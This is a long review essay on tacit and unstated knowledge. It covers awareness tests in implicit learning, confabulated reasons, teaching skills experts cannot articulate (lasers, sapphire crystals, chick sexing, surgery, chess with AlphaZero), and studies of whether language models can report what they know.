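When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often analyze only the participants who scored poorly on the awareness test. If those participants also learned, the researchers conclude that they learned unconsciously. With this method, researchers can seem to find unaware learners even when there are none.

Suppose that the awareness test has ten questions with two answers each, and that all 100 participants are partly aware, so that each would be right 60% of the time in the long run. The chance that one of them gets five or fewer right is

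P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.37

About 37 of the 100 will therefore score at chance or below. A researcher who selects them as unaware will have a group made up entirely of aware people. Their bad luck on the quiz did not affect their reaction times, so they will still show learning. If the quiz had 100 questions, only about 3 people in 100 would score 50 or fewer.

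Shanks shows the same thing by simulating 200 people. Each has a single store of knowledge that affects both their learning score and their awareness score, and chance variation affects each score separately. The average learning score was 101 overall and still 64 among those who scored zero or less for awareness, although the simulation contains no unconscious knowledge. In general, people who score d standard deviations below average on awareness will, on average, score r × d standard deviations below average on learning, where r is the correlation between the two scores. The weaker the correlation, the closer the "unaware" group's average learning score is to the overall average, and if awareness scores were random, the two averages would be expected to be the same.

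Shanks applies this formula to an experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, in which people heard a sound before a puff of air to the eye and learned to blink at the sound. Clark and Squire counted people as unaware if they correctly answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. These people learned to blink when the sound overlapped with the puff, but not when there was a gap between them. The formula predicts this pattern because awareness and learning were almost uncorrelated when the two overlapped, and strongly correlated (about 0.7) when there was a gap. Shanks admits that the formula does not explain why the correlations differed so much. Clark and Squire would attribute the difference to unconscious learning.

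These results leave open whether unaware learners exist. Shanks also simulated a mixed population in which half the people really had no awareness, and selecting low scorers gave the same kind of result. He argues that the method can't tell the two populations apart.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Critics and defenders now agree on much of the method. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) is by 32 researchers with a wide range of views, including Shanks and Vadillo as well as Zoltan Dienes, who defends unconscious knowledge. They recommend asking participants about the very feature that is supposed to influence them, explaining why the results are not due to misclassified participants, and including enough trials in the awareness test. In 12 studies whose data other researchers had reanalysed, the awareness test averaged about 82 trials and the performance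 test about 335.

Stockart and colleagues' recommendations are for experiments with stimuli that people don't consciously perceive. They leave implicit learning outside their definition because people in those experiments see every letter and light clearly and are unaware only of how these affect them. They say, though, that several of the same issues arise in implicit learning.

In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips welcomes most of this advice but expects little agreement to follow. People often score above chance on forced-choice tests while saying they are aware of nothing. Researchers would still disagree, as they do about blindsight, over whether this shows unconscious knowledge or only caution in reporting awareness. More questions and better statistics would make the scores more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both sides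 already accept the scores.

The implicit learning paper *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* concedes that people might pass an awareness test by following a gut feeling that comes from unconscious knowledge. But it objects that researchers who explain passing this way can't also treat failing as proof that the learning was unconscious, since both results would then support their view.

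Dienes gets around the problem by asking people what they based each judgement on. He distinguishes between knowing that a string is legal and knowing what makes it legal, much as native speakers often know that a sentence is wrong without knowing why. Someone who is right more often than chance on answers she calls guesses seems to know neither. *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations* (2026) used this method in an experiment with rhythms. People called about 24% of their answers guesses, and these were right more often than chance. Oddly, the answers they attributed to intuition were not. The experiment tested only 25 people, and cautious people may say "guess" when they are merely unsure.

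*Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (2026) concludes that learning was mainly implicit, partly because neither what people said they had noticed nor how well they could reproduce it consistently predicted how much they learned. The lack of a consistent relationship means little unless both scores are reliable, meaning that the same person would get a similar score again. In several large contextual cueing experiments, the learning score had a reliability of about 0.45, and the least reliable awareness score had a reliability of about 0.34. Even if awareness and learning were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between two such scores would be only √(0.45 × 0.34), or about 0.39, which a small study could easily fail to detect.

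Other recent work favours the critics. *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* (2025) examines how a colour that has signalled a reward draws people's eyes and attention. It finds that this effect, which researchers had often taken for an automatic habit, depends on awareness of the link between the colour and the reward. *Revisiting Hebb* (2026) re-examines an old experiment in which people recall a series of lists and get better at recalling the one that is repeated. It argues that psychologists' long-held belief that this learning was gradual and implicit came from flawed analysis. To show that awareness is necessary, it adds, researchers would need to find that people who never notice the repetition do not improve, and that the others notice it before they improve.

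The order of events is hard to check, however, because asking people about their awareness before the end of an experiment can make their knowledge explicit. *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning* (2025) found this in one of its experiments, so it left its questions about awareness to the end. As a result, the researchers could not tell when participants had become aware.

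It remains unproven that healthy people learn complicated regularities with no awareness at all, and it may be impossible to prove. *Implicit Learning*, a book reviewing fifty years of this research, calls proving a complete absence of awareness "an essentially intractable problem". The more modest claim that people can do more after such training than they can readily say is much better supported, and the critics' own results fit it. People who can pick familiar pairs out of a list often could not have listed them unprompted. Shanks, who does not believe in unconscious knowledge, tried one of these tasks himself. Dienes quotes him as saying that putting what he knew into words, even moments afterwards, seemed to take "a Herculean effort of mental will".

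### Reasons that people make up

People who sort letter strings often say they are guessing. In ordinary life, people who are asked why they did something usually give a reason, which may be wrong. H.M. confabulated when he said he chose objects for their usefulness, and healthy people confabulate too.

In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples of people failing to identify what had influenced their judgements. In the best known, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people chose them. When asked why, people mentioned features such as the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everybody denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people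 have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain themselves with the same plausible theories that an onlooker would use. In several experiments, onlookers who only read about the situation guessed much the same causes as the participants reported.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of these experiments asked participants for something they could not know. If one group sees a film in a noisy room and another sees it in a quiet one, the effect of the noise is a difference between the groups, which a person who was in only one of them can't observe. The agreement between participants and onlookers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both may be right, or may make the same mistake for different reasons.

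The stocking experiment does not have this problem, but Newell and Shanks offered another explanation for it in 2014. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the best so far. Position would then matter only through the order in which they looked. A woman who said "the knit seemed finer" would be wrong about the stockings, but she might be accurately reporting the impression she based her choice on, even though she couldn't say why she had it. In terms of the information criterion, Nisbett and Wilson asked about a remote cause of the choice, not what the shopper had in mind when she made it.

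Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to catch false reasons. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Most of the people who had not noticed explained the choice they had not made, and some cited details that appeared only in the wrong photograph. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

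His remark can't be the real reason he picked the other woman, though it may well be a true account of what he liked about the photograph in his hand. Failing to notice the switch is also less strange than it sounds, because people are poor at matching strangers' faces even with both photographs in front of them, and few expect an experimenter to cheat. The experiment shows that people can invent a reason without realising it, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and his colleagues tried to find out by comparing the reasons people gave for real and switched choices, and found few differences in how detailed, emotional or certain they were. This could mean that people make up reasons for their real choices too, or only that in both cases they were describing the picture they could see.

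Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the trick in 2013, but sometimes interviewed people about their choice before asking for reasons. The interviewer helped them go back over the moment of choosing, including what they had looked at first and what they had noticed next, without asking why they had chosen as they did. After an interview, people detected 80% of the switches, compared with 33% without one. The interview may just have refreshed their memory of the face. Even so, people could evidently report more about their choices than they had when simply asked why.

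## Studies of teaching what experts cannot explain

### Scientists who could not copy an experiment

If good questioning helps people state more of what they know, it may also help teachers pass on more of it. Some of the best-known evidence comes from scientists trying to copy one another's equipment.

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visits and telephone calls to a laboratory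 that already had one, or after someone moved between the two laboratories. Scientists twice tried to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and failed both times.

Some of what the articles lacked was easy to state once somebody had noticed it. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives an example. A scientist building the laser from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. The lead's inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) then stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, without having to know why. The articles didn't say to keep the lead short because people did not realise that its length mattered.

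Scientists left out other details on purpose. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask went home without those details.

Personal contact could also pass on mistakes. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But two other laboratories had built working lasers without it, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

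Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a harder case. Physicists building gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck, a property measured by its "quality factor", or Q. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Western laboratories could not get above about 50 million, and some physicists doubted the Russian results.

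In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then tried 20 different ways of suspending a piece of sapphire he had left behind, until he checked his notebooks and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said. In the summer of 1999 he came back with another piece, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

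To measure Q, physicists hang a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, set it vibrating and see how quickly the vibration dies away. Friction in the thread or its clamp makes the result too low. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk. He sometimes greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, but some of the Glasgow physicists had skin that was too dry for this. His thread was much shorter than theirs, and he saved time on trial runs by not waiting for the best possible vacuum. He would also keep making tiny adjustments for days, when they would have accepted a low result after a morning.

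The Russians had published some of this. Their book said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal, but there are no words for exactly how much to use. It also had a drawing of a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pick up from a visit. The first four are secrets, oversights, things the expert can convey only by pointing or demonstrating, and things that neither person knows to be important. The fifth is knowledge that people acquire without knowing how they do it, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences. Collins saw no sign of this fifth kind in the sapphire case, so the case is a weak example of knowledge that nobody could ever state.

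Such observation can't separate the other kinds very well, since a visit reveals secrets, fills in omissions and allows demonstrations all at once. Checkhov also brought silk thread and a better piece of sapphire, and his visits convinced the Glasgow group that the high values were real, which kept them going through months of failure. To tell which of these mattered, an experimenter would have to give some laboratories a visit and others the same thread and a much fuller manual. A visit was not strictly necessary, because an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian results independently.

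Collins suggests one easy way to improve the manual, which is to state how many attempts the work took. A physicist who reads that the original team needed 165 runs is less likely to give up after 20.

### How steps drop out of an expert's account

The laser builders often did not know what mattered. Experts also leave out things that they once knew perfectly well. In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a theory of how practice could bring this about. A learner driver starts with a fact that she could state, such as "press the clutch before you move the gear lever". She has to recall it and work out what to do, which is slow. Anderson thought that practice then makes two changes:

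1. The fact becomes part of a rule for acting, roughly "if you want to change gear, press the clutch". She can now follow the rule without recalling the sentence.
2. Rules that she always uses one after another merge into a single rule, so that pressing the clutch, moving the lever and releasing the clutch become one step.

If he is right, an experienced driver thinking aloud won't mention the clutch, because she isn't thinking about it. If asked to list the steps, she may count the whole sequence as one. She may even forget the original sentence from lack of use, just as some people can recall their PIN only by moving their fingers over a keypad. The theory applies only to knowledge that began in words. The amnesic patients E.P. and G.P., who learned which objects were correct but could never say so, must have learned in some other way.

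*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach. Researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared what the experts said with a full list of steps drawn up with the help of three other surgeons.

| Type of step | Number on the list | Average share left out |
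|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

Even when the experts mentioned an action, they often didn't explain how to perform it. They explained how for only 13% of the actions on the list.

The researchers then interviewed the same three people using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks about each action and decision. Before prompting, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps. With prompting, the average rose to 31.

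Three people is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. An expert teaching other doctors might also reasonably skip steps those doctors already know. But if the list came from what surgeons had said, some surgeon could state each missing step, and we can't tell from the study whether the operation also involves knowledge that no surgeon can state. Even when prompted, the experts left out 15 steps on average, so a teacher who wants a complete list should probably question several experts.

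Trainees watching a surgeon can't see which alternatives she rejected, so leaving decisions out of an explanation may do the most harm. Researchers can prompt experts to recall these decisions by showing them a recording. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, nine experts watched clips of heart bypass operations and described what the team was thinking. The interviews yielded 137 items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. The study had no comparison interviews without clips, so some of these items might have come up anyway.

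### One minute of instruction for chick sexers

People who sort day-old chicks by sex are a favourite example of experts who can't explain what they do. According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), they claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, on The Last Word on Nothing, quotes a remark one sexer had heard from a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

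Hatcheries that sell eggs want to get rid of male chicks before spending money on feeding them. A chick sexer squeezes the chick to expose a tiny bump, called the bead, and looks at it for about half a second. Professionals can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals who had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their answers. The five estimated that they had taken between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. None remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for, so they had not started with a rule and then forgotten it through practice.

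Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals without seeing any difference between the sexes. He and Shiffrar gave the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each. Once Biederman and Shiffrar knew where to look, they noticed that the genital bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched this difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

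They then asked 36 students and academics with no experience to judge the same 18 pictures. Half then spent about a minute reading a single page that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Everyone judged the pictures again.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the page | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not tested |

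After the instruction, the novices' mistakes also became more like the professionals'. The correlation between which pictures the two groups got wrong rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the page described much the same thing that the professionals were looking at.

A minute of reading did not make novices better chick sexers than the professionals, though. Most of the pictures showed rare types, and professionals can normally squeeze a live bird to see the bead from different angles. Biederman and Shiffrar also found their rule in the 18 pictures they used for the test, so it may work less well on other chicks. The two groups of novices came from different universities, and neither group had to handle a bird.

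The remaining mistakes matter a great deal in a hatchery. Adjusting for how common each type is, Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that the instructed novices would be right 89.8% of the time. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. For every 1,000 chicks, a sexer who was right 99% of the time would earn

990 × 1 − 10 × 35 = 640 cents

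and one who was right 89.8% of the time would get

898 × 1 − 102 × 35 = −2,672 cents

which means he would owe the hatchery $26.72.

Sexers spend most of their years of learning on the rare types, which the rule handles badly. Learning these types takes so long partly because trainees seldom see them. The rarest group of males in the pictures makes up 0.58% of male chicks, so a trainee would see about three in her first thousand birds. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed this up. Trainees would still learn from labelled examples, but they wouldn't have to wait months for the right ones to appear.

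So at least part of a skill that experts call intuition could be put into words, though it took an outsider to do it well. Some chick sexers did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is close to the rule but useless to someone who doesn't know which bump to look at.

### Guidance from records of expert tutors

Researchers can also bypass the interview and study what experts have done. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues had a language model study records of online maths tutoring. Each record ended with a mistake by a child in one of the first five school grades, such as saying that someone who has four cookies and eats three has ten left, and came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors and turned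 their answers into three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. It typically produced about eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

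In the first study, GPT-4o used different kinds of guidance to write replies to 122 new mistakes, then graded the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded. Replies based on guidance from the records scored 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' own three steps, and 0.68 points higher than replies that experts had written.

In the second study, 456 people with no maths tutoring experience read one kind of guidance, or none, and each wrote replies to five mistakes. The table shows how far their replies scored below the experts' on the same scale, this time counting only usefulness and caring.

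| Guidance | Average gap below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing any records | 0.48 |
| Three steps the model wrote from the records | 0.46 |
| Steps the model wrote from the records, as many as it liked | −0.09 |

Only the last kind of guidance did significantly better than the experts' own account. When the model had to fit what it found into three steps, that advantage disappeared. This suggests that the experts' account did worse partly because of its format, since a list of options is harder for a beginner to use than an instruction like "begin by acknowledging the student's effort".

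Most of the gain was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies in the most successful group began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guidance came from the model alone. Expert tutors could easily have told novices to start this way, so I doubt that this counts as knowledge they could not state. Their three steps included encouraging the child as one option but did not single it out.

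The grading is another weakness. In the first study, GPT-4o with no guidance scored only about 0.04 points below the human experts, so the scale seems to measure something other than expertise in teaching. Eight experienced tutors graded a sample of the replies. Overall, their grades agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71), but they agreed less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o's replies based on general tutoring tips from a college website scored about as high overall as those based on the records, though they were less useful. Nobody tested whether any children learned more.

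The title therefore claims too much. But the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that beginners can find guidance drawn from records of experts at work easier to apply than what the experts said in interviews. This result may depend on a capable model, because guidance from an older and weaker one, Claude 3 Haiku, was no better than none.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human, but it can't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lack and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

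The researchers worked with AlphaZero's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while considering a position. In each position the program compares many ways in which the game could continue. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the activations z at least as high a score along the continuation it preferred as along those it rejected:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected), at each step considered

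They called each such set of weights a concept and found positions that fitted it. To check that a concept applied beyond one position, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concepts it could learn, then discarded those that human games captured as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without an explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

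| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept, and there may be no ready word for it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another strong chess network and found that its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the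 centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in its deeper layers.

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. But no other grandmasters took both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions in between, so it is hard to tell why they improved. The researchers divided the puzzles at random and had only a few for each concept, so the second set may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned more generally to expect a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, but point out that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway.

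Results for individual concepts are also inconclusive. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

The researchers ran the comparison missing from the human trial on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more after training on positions that illustrated a concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could do the same with people by showing some grandmasters solutions to unrelated puzzles. Until someone does, the trial is best described in their own terms, as a proof of concept. It makes plausible that strong players can learn from a machine's examples without explanation, but not that these four learned the particular ideas the researchers had found.

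### When to tell, when to show and when to give practice

Telling learners how to make a distinction works best when it depends on a few features they can already perceive. A novice can see whether a bump is round once he knows which bump to look at. A teacher can test whether a skill is like this with little effort by asking experts to mark where they look, having someone else try to name the difference, and giving that description to beginners. If the beginners improve, the skill was easier to describe than it seemed. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the skill can't be described, because the description may be a bad one.

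Showing is better than telling when the learner understands the instruction but the words don't specify an amount. The Glasgow physicists understood "grease the thread", but they had to learn by looking at the crystal how much grease was too much. Showing is also the best way to pass on details that nobody has thought to mention, such as the position of a capacitor. The disadvantage is that learners also copy what doesn't matter, and may spend months machining parts that they could have made from a banister. Once they can get the method to work, they should change one thing at a time to find out which details matter.

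Practice with feedback is necessary when there are many exceptions, when the right response depends on several things at once, or when the learner has to be fast. The teacher doesn't have to know how anyone does the task, as long as someone can supply the right answers. Chick sexers who disagreed about a bird could cut it open to check its sex. A maths tutor is in a harder position, because a child may say "I understand" without understanding, and the tutor may never find out.

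These methods work well together, and it usually makes sense to start with whatever the teacher can explain. A minute of instruction lets beginners focus their practice on the cases it doesn't cover.

Feedback alone also leaves the teacher unsure what the learner has picked up. The uninstructed novices in Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment seem to have assumed that a large bead meant a male, which is true often enough to put them above chance. A trainee who practised mainly on common types might be right so often that nobody would notice she was using the wrong cue. A teacher can check for this by testing her on the exceptions, such as females with a large but hollow bead.

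## Asking language models what they know

Unlike a cyclist, who learns to balance without words, a language model learns almost entirely from words and can act only by writing. It may still be unable to state some of what it knows.

A language model may fail to state what it knows for at least two reasons. First, it writes by calculating how probable each possible next piece of text is and then choosing one, so knowledge that raises the right answer's probability only slightly may never show up in what it writes. Second, the text it learned from describes the world, including other AI systems, but can contain little about how this particular model behaves, because people wrote nearly all of it before the model existed.

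### Words that will not come

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it, but would recognise it and can often guess its first letter. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for something similar in six language models. They showed each model 1,503 English definitions and 903 Chinese ones and asked for the word. Each model answered 21 times per definition, once by always choosing the most probable next piece of text and 20 times by choosing at random according to the probabilities.

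Depending on the model, 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese words, which were harder, never appeared. The models then chose from four options, shown in four different orders, and a word counted as recognised if the model picked it at least three times. Among the words the models had failed to produce, recognised ones outnumbered unrecognised ones by about 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese.

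A model can pass a multiple-choice test by working out which option fits the definition best, even if it would never have thought of the word. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy that came close to fitting, the models consistently picked the decoy in 28–41% of cases. The researchers therefore put more weight on a test without options. They gave the model 20 more attempts with the word's first letter (or first character, in Chinese) as a hint, and compared the results with 20 more attempts without it.

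| After 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter therefore added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. It chose "unilateralism" from the four options every time, and when told that the word began with u, it wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts.

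Three people checked the English definitions by hand, and at least two of them judged that 330 had a single answer. The gain from the letter was almost the same for those definitions, which suggests that it did more than help the models choose between several acceptable answers. In 1,600 English trials with invented words, the models never produced one, so they weren't making up words to fit the hint either.

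The controls can't rule out that the models were searching. A crossword solver given a definition and the first letter u can run through words beginning with u until one fits, even if the definition alone hadn't brought that word to mind. Searching would also explain why invented words never appear and why a wrong letter hurts performance. Xia and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation comes from decoys that fitted the definition about as well as the right word. The models produced the right word 62% of the time when given its first letter, but produced the decoy only 33% of the time when given the decoy's first letter. But this comparison used only 44 English definitions, and in Chinese the two rates were nearly equal (32% and 31%).

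Some simple arithmetic shows how little hidden knowledge the effect may need. Suppose a definition gives "isolationism" a probability of 98%, "unilateralism" 1%, and all other words beginning with u 0.2% between them. The chance that "unilateralism" doesn't appear in 20 random attempts is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the letter u simply rules out every word that begins with something else, the probability of "unilateralism" becomes

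1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83

In this example, "unilateralism" was a distant second choice all along, and the hint removed the first choice. Nothing blocked the model from saying the word. If a person is unable to state something only when no question would draw it out, then by the same standard the model was able to state it.

The models were poor at reporting which words they could almost recall. Xia and colleagues let them reply either that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. When asked right after a wrong answer, they were about as likely to give the tip-of-the-tongue reply for words they couldn't recognise as for words they could (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means equally likely). How often a model gave this reply depended mainly on who had built it. In a wider test of fourteen models, one gave it for 4 of the 1,503 English words and another for 1,468, though the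 second failed on only about one and a half times as many words as the first.

The models' ratings of their own confidence also barely predicted whether they would produce the word. The agreement among a model's 20 answers predicted this much better. But no measurement reliably separated the words a model could recognise from those it couldn't, partly because the models failed to recognise so few words. So the experiment doesn't show that the models had this information and failed to report it. It also didn't test people, who might have struggled with the same words.

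### Answers that models rank first but never give

With facts, the right answer can be even harder to draw out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who is married to a certain person, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the answers:

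K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

For example, if the answers to a question about the capital of France include "Paris", "the city of Paris" and three wrong cities, there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If five of them are in the right order, K is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Some scoring methods used only what an outsider could observe, such as how likely the model was to write the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. The probe ranked answers better than any of the external methods in all three models. Its score was 40% higher than theirs on average, and the gap ranged from 14% to 57% across models.

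For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never given it. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row probably has less than about a 0.3% chance of giving the right answer on any one attempt.

This resembles the difference between recognition and recall in people, who know several times as many faces as they can list in an hour. But people can say they know a face when they see it, whereas asking the model whether the right answer was true or false still recovered less than the probe did. However, some of the probe's success may come from its training on about 2,000 other questions with marked answers, and not from the model. The researchers also tried only a few ways of asking, and a better question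 might narrow the gap.

### Rules picked up in training

Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, can give the model a habit that nobody has described to it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of particular behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The examples contained no descriptions of the behaviour, but the models could sometimes describe it when asked about themselves afterwards.

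*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) suggests that a model may be able to describe its own habits accurately without having noticed them. It reports that a very small adjustment to a model is enough to produce accurate self-description, and that adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations can reproduce the whole effect. If the same change makes a model choose risky options and call itself a risk-taker, the description may not depend on any knowledge of the choices. Similarly, a man in a gloomy mood may act gloomily and describe himself as gloomy without having looked back over what he did.

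Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found that training can also make a model worse at describing its rules. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version of the training, the model imitated recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. In the other, it wrote its own recipes and got a higher reward for each banned ingredient it left out. Neither version mentioned a rule. Agarwal then asked several questions about each of 100 new dishes.

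| | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what it would cook with, it named none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Asked what a chef would use, it named at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five that it listed as ingredients it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The model learned to follow the rule about nine times out of ten but almost never stated it. This doesn't establish that it was unable to state the rule, because doing so requires writing words like "garlic" and "butter", which it had learned not to write. The second row of the table shows that it largely stopped using them even when describing other cooks. A fairer test would let it answer by picking numbers from a list, so it never had to write a banned word.

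The fall from 0.48 is also hard to interpret, because the untrained model had no such rule to report. It followed the rule for only 4% of dishes, so when it named banned ingredients, it was presumably guessing. When Agarwal told the model it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which, the untrained version named at least one of the five 65% of the time. After training, this fell to about 19%.

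Agarwal argues that the trained model still had access to the rule, because what it said it would use matched its later recipes for 87.8% of ingredients. Always guessing the most common outcome for each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. But when the model leaves garlic out of a list of things it would use, it may be repeating the habit in a shorter form rather than describing it. It is also unclear which model the 87.8% figure comes from, because the recipes in this part of the study left out garlic only 19% of the time. That can't be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients in nine recipes out of ten.

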